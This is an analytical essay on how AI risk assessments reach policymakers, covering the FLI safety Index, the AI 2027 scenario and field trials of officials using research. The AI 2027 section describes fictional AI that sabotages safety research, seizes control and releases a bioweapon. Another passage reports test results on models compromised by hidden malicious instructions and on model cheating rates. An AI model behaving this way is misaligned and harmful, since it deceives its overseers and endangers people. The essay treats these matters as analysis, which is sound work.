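The Future of Life Institute hopes that comparable grades will create "reputational pressure", according to its summary of the Index. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions. He took the rise in participation as a sign that companies care. That is possible, but answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, so a company can improve its grade just by replying.

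There is no clear public example of a company changing a safety practice because of its grade. Meta comes closest, since it published a more detailed safety framework and rose from sixth to fourth place. But several companies expanded their frameworks at about the same time, and the institute notes that legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were approaching. Those deadlines explain the timing better than the grades do.

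In July the reviewers advised OpenAI to assess the risks of models before using them widely inside the company. In August OpenAI tightened the monitoring of its internal tests, but it attributed that change to the breach and to Astra, and did not mention the Index.

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. All four had already received public grades by then. Anthropic still kept its C+ and its first place.

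Companies have also easily dismissed bad grades. When The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) asked about the previous edition, Google DeepMind said it would keep improving safety as its models became more capable, and xAI sent what seemed to be an automatic reply, "Legacy media lies". Most of the others did not reply immediately. The Index's clearest practical result is the survey answers, which made information about whistleblower policies and outside testing public. Officials writing rules on those subjects can use that information even if the grades don't affect the companies.

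### Objections to the panel and the weights

Axios points out that the Future of Life Institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. They include Stuart Russell and David Krueger, professors who often warn about the dangers of advanced AI. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for regulation. In early 2026 the institute launched its own multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in the United States, so it has an interest in finding that voluntary safety measures are inadequate.

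The institute replies that it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and that the reviewers, not its staff, decide the grades. It also publishes the evidence, so a company can point to anything wrong or missing. Elon Musk helped fund the institute in its early years, but this does not seem to have led to favourable treatment, since his company xAI received an F.

The ranking also depends less on the reviewers' fears about existential risk than critics might expect. Excluding the existential safety domain from the average would raise Anthropic to a B-, but the top four companies would stay in the same order. The reviewers' outlook could still affect how strictly they grade the other domains. Outsiders cannot check this because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Publishing the grades without names would show whether one or two strict reviewers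 had pulled the averages down.

The choice of indicators is harder to defend. One of them records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the statement, a group including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists have found a safe way to do so. A company could test its models carefully and still oppose such a ban, so counting its refusal against it mixes a judgement of its safety practices with one of its politics.

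Letting reviewers choose their own weights makes this problem worse, because nobody outside the panel can tell how much the endorsement counted. A company also can't be sure which improvement would raise its grade. Fixed weights would have a drawback too, since companies could then collect the easiest points and neglect the rest. The institute partly makes up for the uncertainty by giving each company specific recommendations. It could also publish a second set of scores with fixed weights to show whether the choice of weights affects the ranking.

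Mistral, which came last, objects that the institute's approach penalises companies that release their models' weights. It told Axios that its customers can add the safety controls they need, and that open models allow independent scrutiny. The complaint is fair for indicators that assume the developer controls how people use a model, but it does not explain why Mistral had no complete safety framework to show the reviewers. Meta has also released model weights, and it has published a framework.

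Direct tests of models give some support to the worry about open weights. In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker of how models behave as agents, and found that open models were generally easier to manipulate. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, hidden malicious instructions compromised one of Nvidia's open models 94.3 percent of the time and the best of Google's closed models 2.3 percent of the time. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and controls the findings, though it developed 12 new tests with Nvidia.

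The tracker gives developers a clearer target than the Index does, because a company can repeat a test after fixing a model and see whether its score has changed. It also shows how much a ranking depends on what the testers measure. Google's newest models were the hardest to manipulate, but another of its models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had a cheating rate of 62.8 percent, among the worst in the comparison. But tests of released models cannot show how a company handles warning signs during training, so they would not have revealed OpenAI's mistake in May.

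## AI 2027 and the use of a scenario to reach officials and the public

Investigations and grades deal with what developers have already done. In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues tried to describe what developers would do next. In their month-by-month story, AI overtakes people at every kind of mental work by the end of 2027, and in one of the two endings it kills almost everyone. The authors do not answer to any developer, so this is an independent risk assessment, but it is unusual because it consists mostly of forecasts told as fiction.

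### The story and the forecasts behind it

The story begins in mid-2025 with AI assistants that can order a burrito but often bungle their tasks. By early 2026, OpenBrain, a fictional American company, is using AI to make software progress 1.5 times as fast as people could alone. In early 2027, when AI can do nearly all of OpenBrain's coding, China steals the weights of the company's best model, narrowing its lead.

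Better models then speed up the research that produces the next ones, which leads to superintelligence within about a year. Staff find signs that the models are sabotaging safety research, someone leaks the evidence to the New York Times, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

If the committee votes to keep racing, the models build successors that share their goals, gradually take control of government and industry, and release a biological weapon in 2030. If it votes to slow down, the company switches to a safer way of building AI and succeeds just in time. The authors thought the first ending was more likely.

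Eli Lifland, one of AI 2027's authors, said in a 2026 interview on episode 50 of the podcast AXRP that he and his co-authors had tried to write a good ending that did not depend on making AI safe within two or three months, but could not find a politically realistic way to allow more time. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, told Lawfare, a law and policy site, that many plans for AI prove unworkable once somebody works out how to carry them out.

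Five supplements give detailed forecasts of computing power, security, AI's goals, the date when AI automates coding and the speed of progress after that. Lifland explained that the computing forecasts fed into the story, but that the work on dates came later, when moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. The supplement on dates mainly explains the authors' reasoning, though readers could easily assume that the story's dates came from these models.

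### Who wrote it and who paid

Kokotajlo had worked on governance at OpenAI and called for more transparency from AI companies when he left. He then founded the AI Futures Project, the non-profit that published *AI 2027*. He wrote the scenario with Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI safety advocacy group; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student specialising in AI chips. Hundreds of people reviewed the text, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. The project thanks Bengio, among others, as well as the AI critic Gary Marcus, who later attacked the scenario.

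Donations and research grants, not companies or governments, pay for most of the project's work, according to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals. A wiki entry, *AI Futures Project*, mentions $80,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives most of its money to AI safety.

The project has one financial tie to a developer. Jonas Vollmer, who runs its communications and operations, also helps manage Macroscopic Ventures, a fund that invested early in Anthropic, according to Scott Alexander's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*. Vollmer gave feedback on the scenario but did not write it. Several authors had spent years working on AI safety, which is a likelier source of bias because they probably found a catastrophic ending easier to believe than most researchers would.

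### How it spread

Lifland said the authors wanted a story because people are more likely to finish one than an abstract argument, and because it makes the risk feel "more pressing or real". Alexander, a popular blogger, volunteered to rewrite their drafts, including the final one. Lifland thought Alexander probably contributed a great deal to the scenario's success, although he spent much less time on it than the others. Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit that runs online forums, built a website with a panel of forecasts beside the text.

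The authors then gave interviews on shows with very different audiences. Kokotajlo appeared on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork and on the show of the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. He and Alexander talked to Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast is popular in the AI industry. Within a few weeks, almost a million people had visited the website and 166,000 had watched the Patel interview, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. YouTube channels also made videos about the scenario, and one channel's page-by-page recap drew 575 comments.

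These are the project's own figures, and not everyone who visited the website necessarily finished the story. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a later podcast, say millions read it. Even the lower figure is a very large audience for a document about AI risk.

The AI 2027 team also ran a four-hour exercise in which 8 to 14 people act out events from April 2027 onwards. When it starts, an American company has AI that codes better than any person, and China has stolen it. Most sessions end with superintelligence, and a few with a world war. The project has run the exercise more than 30 times, and participants have included congressional staff, journalists, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A staffer who takes part has to decide what a government should do, unlike someone listening to an interview. It is unclear whether any participants have used the experience at work.

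### What the vice president said

The best evidence that AI 2027 reached a senior official comes from the US vice president, JD Vance. On 15 May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat published a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. When Douthat interviewed Vance soon afterwards, in *JD Vance on his faith and Trump’s most controversial policies*, Vance said he had not listened to the podcast but had "read the paper of the guy that you had on". Axios' *First look* (2026) also reports that he read AI 2027.

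Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a critique posted on LessWrong, quotes this answer as proof that the scenario had completely failed to make Vance take a pause seriously.

Vance could have dismissed the idea of a pause and did not, but his answer is weak evidence of conceptual use. Douthat brought up the pause, and American officials were worried about losing technological races to China long before AI 2027. Nothing in the exchange shows that reading AI 2027 changed Vance's thinking.

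Members of Congress were discussing similar risks by then. The House Select Committee on the CCP held a hearing in June 2025, recorded in *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said that nobody should release AI, American or Chinese, until "we know it's safe", and announced a bill on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Representative Jill Tokuda called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described such remarks as something that would have been unthinkable a few months earlier.

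AI 2027 had come out less than three months before, so it could have influenced the two members. However, neither cited it in those remarks, and Tokuda credited the testimony of a witness, a Mr Beall. The scenario may have contributed to a change of mood in Washington, but so may the rapid progress of AI. No public evidence links the scenario to a particular law or order.

Any influence AI 2027 had may also have pushed policy in a direction its authors didn't want. Marcus writes in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that many of its talking points resonated in Washington, and he compares material like it to marketing for AI companies. A reader who believes superintelligence is two years away and China is close behind has reasons both to slow down and to hurry. The full title of the June hearing was "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead".

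Lifland thought people who entered AI safety because of AI 2027 probably had a clearer picture of what might go wrong than those who entered for other reasons. But he was disappointed that so few readers wrote good alternative scenarios, for which the project had offered $2,500 each.

### A model that hardly noticed its starting point

The most damaging technical criticism concerned the forecast of when AI would automate coding. One version of the forecast extrapolated the trend in AI's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long a person would need. This version allowed for superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

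Suppose the task length AI can handle first doubles in six months, and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. Even an endless series of doublings would then take only 60 months (6 ÷ 0.1). The model would therefore reach tasks of any length within five years, whether AI starts with tasks of one second or one hour. Peter Johnson, a reader, complained that even "a sloth with an abacus" would become AGI within a few years.

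The AI Futures Project admitted that it had built this part in a "quick-and-dirty" way. It replied that the trend was a real possibility for recent models and was never meant to apply beyond them. It also said it had relied more on a second method, which estimated when AI would master a set of research tasks and then added time for the gaps between such tests and real work.

A blogger called titotal later published a longer critique. It pointed out, among other things, that a graph the team had posted on Twitter did not closely match the model's typical results, and the team agreed. Lifland told AXRP that titotal had made some good points, which led the team to adjust the model, but had been too dismissive of this kind of forecasting in general. In July 2025 Lifland moved his median date for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. No one has shown that the forecast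 had a similarly clear effect on a government.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, objected that companies need successful products to keep attracting investors, and that serving customers takes computing power away from research. The AI Futures Project answered that private demonstrations would keep investors paying for the year or so that its intelligence explosion would last. That is plausible only if the explosion is as fast as the scenario assumes, which is the point in dispute.

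### Whether a vivid story misleads

Adding detail to a story makes it less probable but can make it feel more probable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this with professional forecasters in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that this would happen and the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group's average estimate was higher, at 0.47 percent compared with 0.14 percent, even though both events together can't be more likely than the diplomatic break alone.

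Stories can also affect beliefs for longer than statistics do. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), the economists Thomas Graeber, Christopher Roth and Florian Zimmermann gave participants either statistics or an account of a single case, and measured their beliefs immediately and a day later. The effect of the statistics faded by 73 percent over the day, and that of the stories by 32 percent. If this carries over to AI risk, an official may remember OpenBrain long after forgetting a probability from a consensus report. But neither experiment involved officials or AI, and writing a law takes months, not a day.

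Lifland did not claim that the details were likely. AI 2027 gives the AI in its story a specific set of goals that the authors thought had perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance of being right, because a definite guess gives critics something to dispute. Lifland also put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at under 50 percent. The authors included two endings partly to avoid seeming too certain. Marcus thought there was only a very small probability that events would go exactly as described. The authors largely agree with him on that narrow point, but readers who skip the notes will not see the odds they gave.

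### What happened when the dates moved

The title made this problem worse. At publication, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was already 2028, and Alexander subtitled his launch post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Kokotajlo and his coauthors chose 2027 as one of the most likely single years, which can be earlier than the median. Suppose, for example, that a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest each have a 30 percent chance of delaying AI. A story in which only likely things happen leaves all three out, even though, if they are independent, there is a 66 percent chance that at least one of them delays AI.

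The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* shows that the authors kept revising their median forecasts for when AGI would arrive. They define AGI as AI that is better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
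| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The Guardian reported the change under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The project complained that the Guardian, the Independent and others had exaggerated the shift by comparing the year it had previously considered most likely with its new median. The complaint was fair, but the project conceded that it had not shown its old medians very prominently. Marcus used the later dates to declare the doomsday scenario "officially" postponed. It is unclear whether officials used them in a similar way.

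In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The project had expected a score of 85 percent on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. Most of the qualitative predictions held up, though the leading American companies were closer together than in the scenario.

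The forecasters had reason to grade themselves generously, but they chose a less flattering method, averaging within categories first so that the many predictions about computing power would not dominate. A plain average of all the predictions would have put progress at 75 percent of the scenario's pace. Their later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. The scenario was too fast, but by much less than jokes about its title suggest.

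In July 2026 the project published a sequel, *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Unlike *AI 2027*, which was a prediction, the sequel is openly a recommendation. According to Axios, it also calls for more transparency from developers and for spreading power among more companies and countries. The newsletter *FP! Week In Review #41* dismissed the idea of such a US-China deal as absurd. Because the two scenarios are separate documents, a government can more easily reject the sequel's policy while still taking the warning in *AI 2027* seriously.

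## Field experiments on whether officials act on research

JD Vance read *AI 2027*, and Gavin Newsom signed a law that drew on a report he had commissioned. Nobody can observe what either man would have done without the document, so its influence is open to dispute. In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random which officials receive some information, so that the informed and uninformed groups otherwise differ only by chance, including in how interested they already were. If the informed group then adopts a policy more often, and the difference is too large to be luck, the information caused it.

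*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two such trials in Brazil, with officials from 2,150 municipalities. Brazilian mayors suit this kind of study because there are thousands of them, voters elect them directly, and they can decide much on their own. The researchers worked through the National Confederation of Municipalities, a nonpartisan association whose conferences the mayors already attended.

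### What officials would pay for a result

One trial tested whether officials want research and whether it changes their minds. At 14 conferences in 2017 and 2018, 764 officials, about half of them mayors, used a tablet to answer questions about early childhood development programmes. They first estimated how much such a programme would improve children's cognitive skills in their own municipality. They could then see the result of one of four real studies, from Colombia, Jamaica, Michigan and the United States as a whole. Before deciding whether to see it, they were told only where the study had taken place and how many people it covered.

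Officials each had 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, and stated the most tickets they would give up to see a research result. A tablet then drew a random number. Officials who had bid at least that number gave up only the number drawn and saw the result. They had no reason to misstate how much they valued the result, because a low bid risked missing a result they wanted and a high bid risked giving up more tickets than it was worth to them. The number drawn was usually zero, so 80 to 90 percent of officials would see a result whatever they bid, which let the researchers also measure how the less curious officials reacted.

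Almost all the officials bid something, and the average bid was 45 tickets, worth roughly $36. They offered about 9 percent more for large studies than for small ones. The researchers were surprised that officials offered no more for studies from Colombia and Jamaica, which are closer to Brazil in income, than for American ones.

Officials who saw a study's result moved their estimates about a third of the way towards it on average. Suppose a mayor expects a programme to raise test scores by 0.4 standard deviations, about what two extra years of high school would add, and then learns that a study found 0.1. If she updates by the average amount, her new estimate is 0.3 (⅔ × 0.4 + ⅓ × 0.1). But about 28 percent of officials did not change their estimate, and 15 percent moved away from the study's result. Some of these responses may be artefacts of the tablet, which accepted answers only in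 steps of 0.1.

The officials also paid too little attention to the size of a study. The Colombian study covered about 11 times as many people as the Jamaican one. If the studies differed in reliability only because of their size, a consistent reader would give the Colombian result about 11 times as much weight, relative to her earlier belief, as the Jamaican one. The officials gave it 1.8 times as much. They may have trusted the small study too much, the large one too little, or both.

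Hjort and colleagues found no sign that officials favoured good news about the programmes or results that confirmed what they already thought. They report that Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville did find a preference for good news when they showed a hypothetical study to participants at a World Bank workshop. Those participants also neglected how precise a result was, and many did not change their minds at all. The two exercises differed in their participants, subjects and materials, so it is hard to say why only one found the bias. Evidence that officials read research even-handedly is mixed, even on subjects as uncontroversial as preschool programmes and school meals.

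These changes of mind all happened within minutes, and the officials were spending lottery tickets, not public money. They may also have wanted to please the researchers. The other Brazilian trial is more informative about policy because it measured what municipalities did more than a year later.

### A briefing on reminder letters

In October and November 2016, 1,818 mayors of small and medium-sized municipalities came to a conference for newly elected and re-elected mayors. The researchers picked 881 of them at random and invited them, by email and text message, to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue. A Brazilian instructor explained that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, and presented the results of several trials. In Peru, simple reminders had raised compliance by 10 percent, and reminders that also mentioned that most people pay on time had raised it by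 20 percent. The mayors saw a template letter and took home a printed summary.

Interviewers telephoned the municipalities between 15 and 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had received an invitation, and reached a mayor or a tax official in 81 percent of them. Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality sent reminders by 10.3 percentage points, from a base of 31.7 percent.

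Several checks support the result. The estimate is almost the same for tax officials as for mayors, who had more reason to claim they had followed the advice. The tax officials' estimates of the letters' effect had also become more accurate, so the information had spread from the mayors to the people who would send the letters. Attendance did not affect the use of online procurement, a policy the session had not covered. It also did not affect discounts and other financial incentives to pay tax, as it might have if the session had merely reminded mayors that tax revenue matters.

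The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The standard error is 5.3 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 21 points. It is also unclear which part of the session produced the effect. Hjort and colleagues concede that a recommendation without supporting evidence might have worked as well.

### Being invited and attending

The 10-point figure is the effect of a mayor attending. The effect of inviting a mayor was much smaller, because only 37.9 percent of those invited attended and an invitation could have little effect on the rest.

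Among 1,000 mayors who weren't invited, about 317 would have municipalities that send reminders. Among 1,000 who were invited, 379 would attend. Attending raises the chance that a municipality sends reminders by 10.3 percentage points, so about 39 more municipalities would send them, for a total of 356. That is about four more municipalities for every 100 mayors invited, or about ten for every 100 who attended.

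The researchers estimated the effect of attending by dividing the difference in adoption between invited and uninvited mayors, about 3.9 points, by the share who attended because of the invitation, 0.379. The result is about 10.3 points. They compared the whole invited group with the whole uninvited group because the lottery made only those groups comparable. Mayors chose for themselves whether to attend. Those with a college education were 15 points more likely to attend, and they might have been quicker to adopt the letters anyway.

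The division is valid only if the invitations had no effect except through attendance. This is nearly true. The researchers later emailed the absent mayors a link to the summary, but few opened it. The result also applies only to mayors who would attend such a session if invited. A compulsory briefing would also reach the others, who might care less.

An organisation deciding whether to hold a launch event should expect something like the smaller effect, because most of the people it invites will not attend. The larger figure is relevant to someone who already has a minister attending. J-PAL's *Informing Policy with Research in Brazil*, a summary from a research centre that promotes randomised trials, correctly gives the 10 points as the effect of participation. But it introduces the finding by stating that "those who were invited" were more likely to adopt the policy, so a hurried reader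 could easily take the 10 points as the effect of being invited.

### Why US cities dropped letters that worked

When officials ran a study themselves, lack of information cannot explain their failure to act on it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 trials that 30 American cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments apply psychology to their services. Each trial tested a small change in how a city wrote to people, such as a simpler letter about unpaid traffic fines. Conditions for using the research were unusually good because city staff had helped design the messages, lawyers had cleared them, and the evidence came from the city's own residents.

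Starting in 2021, the researchers asked every department involved whether it had used a tested message since the trial. Only 27 percent had. The researchers also asked 118 people, mostly academics and staff of similar government teams, to predict the results.

| Kind of trial | Predicted adoption | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Message had no effect or a negative one | 11% | 25% (4 of 16) |
| Positive effect, not statistically significant | 23% | 25% (6 of 24) |
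| Positive and statistically significant effect | 47% | 30% (10 of 33) |
| Message was new | 30% | 12% (6 of 52) |
| Message changed one the city already sent | 41% | 67% (14 of 21) |

Cities were hardly more likely to keep a message that had clearly worked than one that had failed, although the forecasters had expected them to keep what worked. Cities even dropped new messages that had raised the response by more than 20 percentage points. Their decisions depended far more on whether they had been sending some version of the message before the trial.

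DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to organisational inertia. If a city already mails a yearly notice about business taxes, a staff member is already assigned to send it, and changing the wording takes an afternoon. A new notice needs staff time and a manager who wants it, and nobody is assigned to keep sending it after the trial. In 46 of the 52 trials of new messages, the city sent no version of the message afterwards.

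Other explanations fit less well. The cost of paper and postage cannot be the main reason, because the gap was about as wide for emails and texts. The explanation also cannot be that well-run cities both send more letters and learn more from trials, because the gap appears between trials in the same city too. Still, nobody assigned new and existing messages to cities at random, so this is weaker causal evidence than the Brazilian trial.

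Evidence seemed to influence cities' decisions when they were revising a message they already sent. Cities adopted 90 percent of the revisions that had a statistically significant benefit and 45 percent of the rest, though this comparison rests on only 21 trials.

City officials gave a similar account when the researchers asked what would help them adopt a successful message. They said it would help most if their leaders made it a priority, and rated stronger evidence and reminders as the least helpful. One wrote that evaluation was an "extra" on top of people's regular jobs. The researchers estimated that the cities got only about a third of the improvement they would have had if they had kept every message that worked.

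Other evidence points to the same pattern. DellaVigna and colleagues cite work by Michael Kremer and others, which found that projects funded by the US foreign aid agency were three times as likely to spread widely if they used an existing distribution network. They also reanalysed the Brazilian data and found that the briefing may have had more effect where municipalities already sent letters, though they acknowledge that a different model fits the data as well.

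### Matching researchers with congressional offices

In *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021) tested whether organised contact with researchers could change how members of the US Congress use evidence. They randomly assigned 96 congressional offices working on child and family policy to two groups. One group received publicly available research materials. In the other, trained staff asked each office what it was working on and what it needed to know, then matched it with a team of suitable researchers and arranged meetings.

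Afterwards, the offices with researchers valued research about 7 percent more highly as a way of understanding issues (conceptual use). There was no detectable difference in how much they valued it for making specific decisions or defending positions they already held. This fits Weiss's view that research mostly works by changing how officials see a problem.

The two groups introduced bills on children and families at similar rates, but Crowley and colleagues found that 23.3 percent more of the offices with researchers introduced a bill that referred to research. Across the whole trial, 108 of the 405 bills on these subjects referred to research.

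The bills are better evidence than the survey, because staff who have just received free help may praise research out of politeness. Even so, the bills don't show that research changed what the legislation would do. The count included bills that only called for further studies, and a member can cite a study to support a decision she had already made. The matched researchers could also suggest wording, so they may have written some of the references themselves. The trial didn't cover whether the bills passed, and the team was testing its own programme.

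The trial also enrolled 226 researchers and randomly assigned them to the programme or to a standard training course. Those on the standard course had less and less contact with policymakers as the trial went on, while those in the programme maintained theirs. Without support, scientists may therefore stop contacting officials who are still willing to listen.

### What carries over to AI risk

Reminder letters are among the easiest policies for a government to adopt. They cost little, no industry lobbied against them, a mayor could order them alone, and the extra revenue helped her own budget. A rule on frontier AI imposes costs on some of the world's richest companies and needs a legislature or several governments to agree. Its main benefit is preventing disasters, for which politicians get little credit. A briefing on AI risk would therefore probably do less for legislation than the four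 extra adoptions per 100 invitations suggest, at least in ordinary times. The effect might be larger in a policy window, but none of these trials tested that.

The mayors' evidence also differed in kind, because it showed that a particular policy worked and came with a template for carrying it out. Most AI assessments describe dangers, and there are few measurements of what any AI rule achieves. An official convinced by the International AI Safety Report still has to find a remedy elsewhere. The California report came closer to the Brazilian session by listing what developers should disclose about outside testers, but most of that list was lost in the bargaining over SB 53, a stage the Brazilian letters did not have to go through.

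The Brazilian officials' even-handedness is the finding least likely to apply to AI risk assessments. They had little reason to resist a study of preschool children in Jamaica. A legislator whose party has promised to beat China in AI, or whose district hopes for a data centre, has more at stake when she reads that safeguards are failing. Vivalt and Coville found that some officials favour good news even about cash transfers and school meals, and the same tendency could make them too ready to believe reassuring results about AI.

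Officials reading AI risk assessments will probably neglect sample size too, because psychologists have found this neglect in many groups of people and on many subjects. These assessments put large studies next to small ones, and tests of a single model next to trends across dozens, and officials are likely to treat them as more alike than they should. Writers can help by stating plainly how confident they are in each finding, so that readers don't have to work it out from the number of participants.

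Inertia should also limit the use of AI research, and it may be stronger in national governments, where starting something new needs more approvals. Officials are more likely to act on a finding about AI if they can add it to existing work, such as a software purchasing contract, a test that AISI already runs or the EU AI Office's requests for information. Proposals for a new auditing system or international agency have to overcome inertia as well as opposition. SB 53 fits this pattern because it kept the frameworks that developers had already promised and dropped the new audits. But companies also fought the audits, so we can't tell from one law how much inertia and opposition each mattered.

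Who delivers the evidence and how local it is may also matter. The Brazilian mayors heard it from a Brazilian instructor at their own association's conference. *Determinants of using children's mental health research in policymaking* reports that, in field experiments in the United States and Britain, policymakers engaged more with a summary when its data described the area they serve. This is compatible with the Brazilian officials' interest in American studies, because an official can accept foreign evidence that a policy works and still want local evidence that her voters have the problem. For AI, this favours national briefings like the Kenyan launch over sending every ministry the same 220-page document.

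Trials on AI itself could replace some of this guesswork. A survey of the field by DellaVigna and colleagues lists one in which Sultan Mehmood and others gave 301 deputy ministers in Pakistan training in AI. The trial measured their support for AI in policy, not how they would respond to a warning about AI.

Researchers can learn less from such trials about the largest decisions, because there are few governments to study. Suppose they briefed half of the UN's 193 member states on an AI policy that 32 percent would adopt anyway. They would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the briefing raised adoption by nearly 20 percentage points. Detecting a four-point effect, like that of the Brazilian invitations, with the same probability would take more than 4,000 governments. Researchers could instead randomise briefings among the thousands of state legislators in the United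 States and count the questions they ask and the bills they introduce. A particular treaty or federal law is adopted only once, so researchers will always have to trace its causes through drafts, records and accounts from the people who were there.
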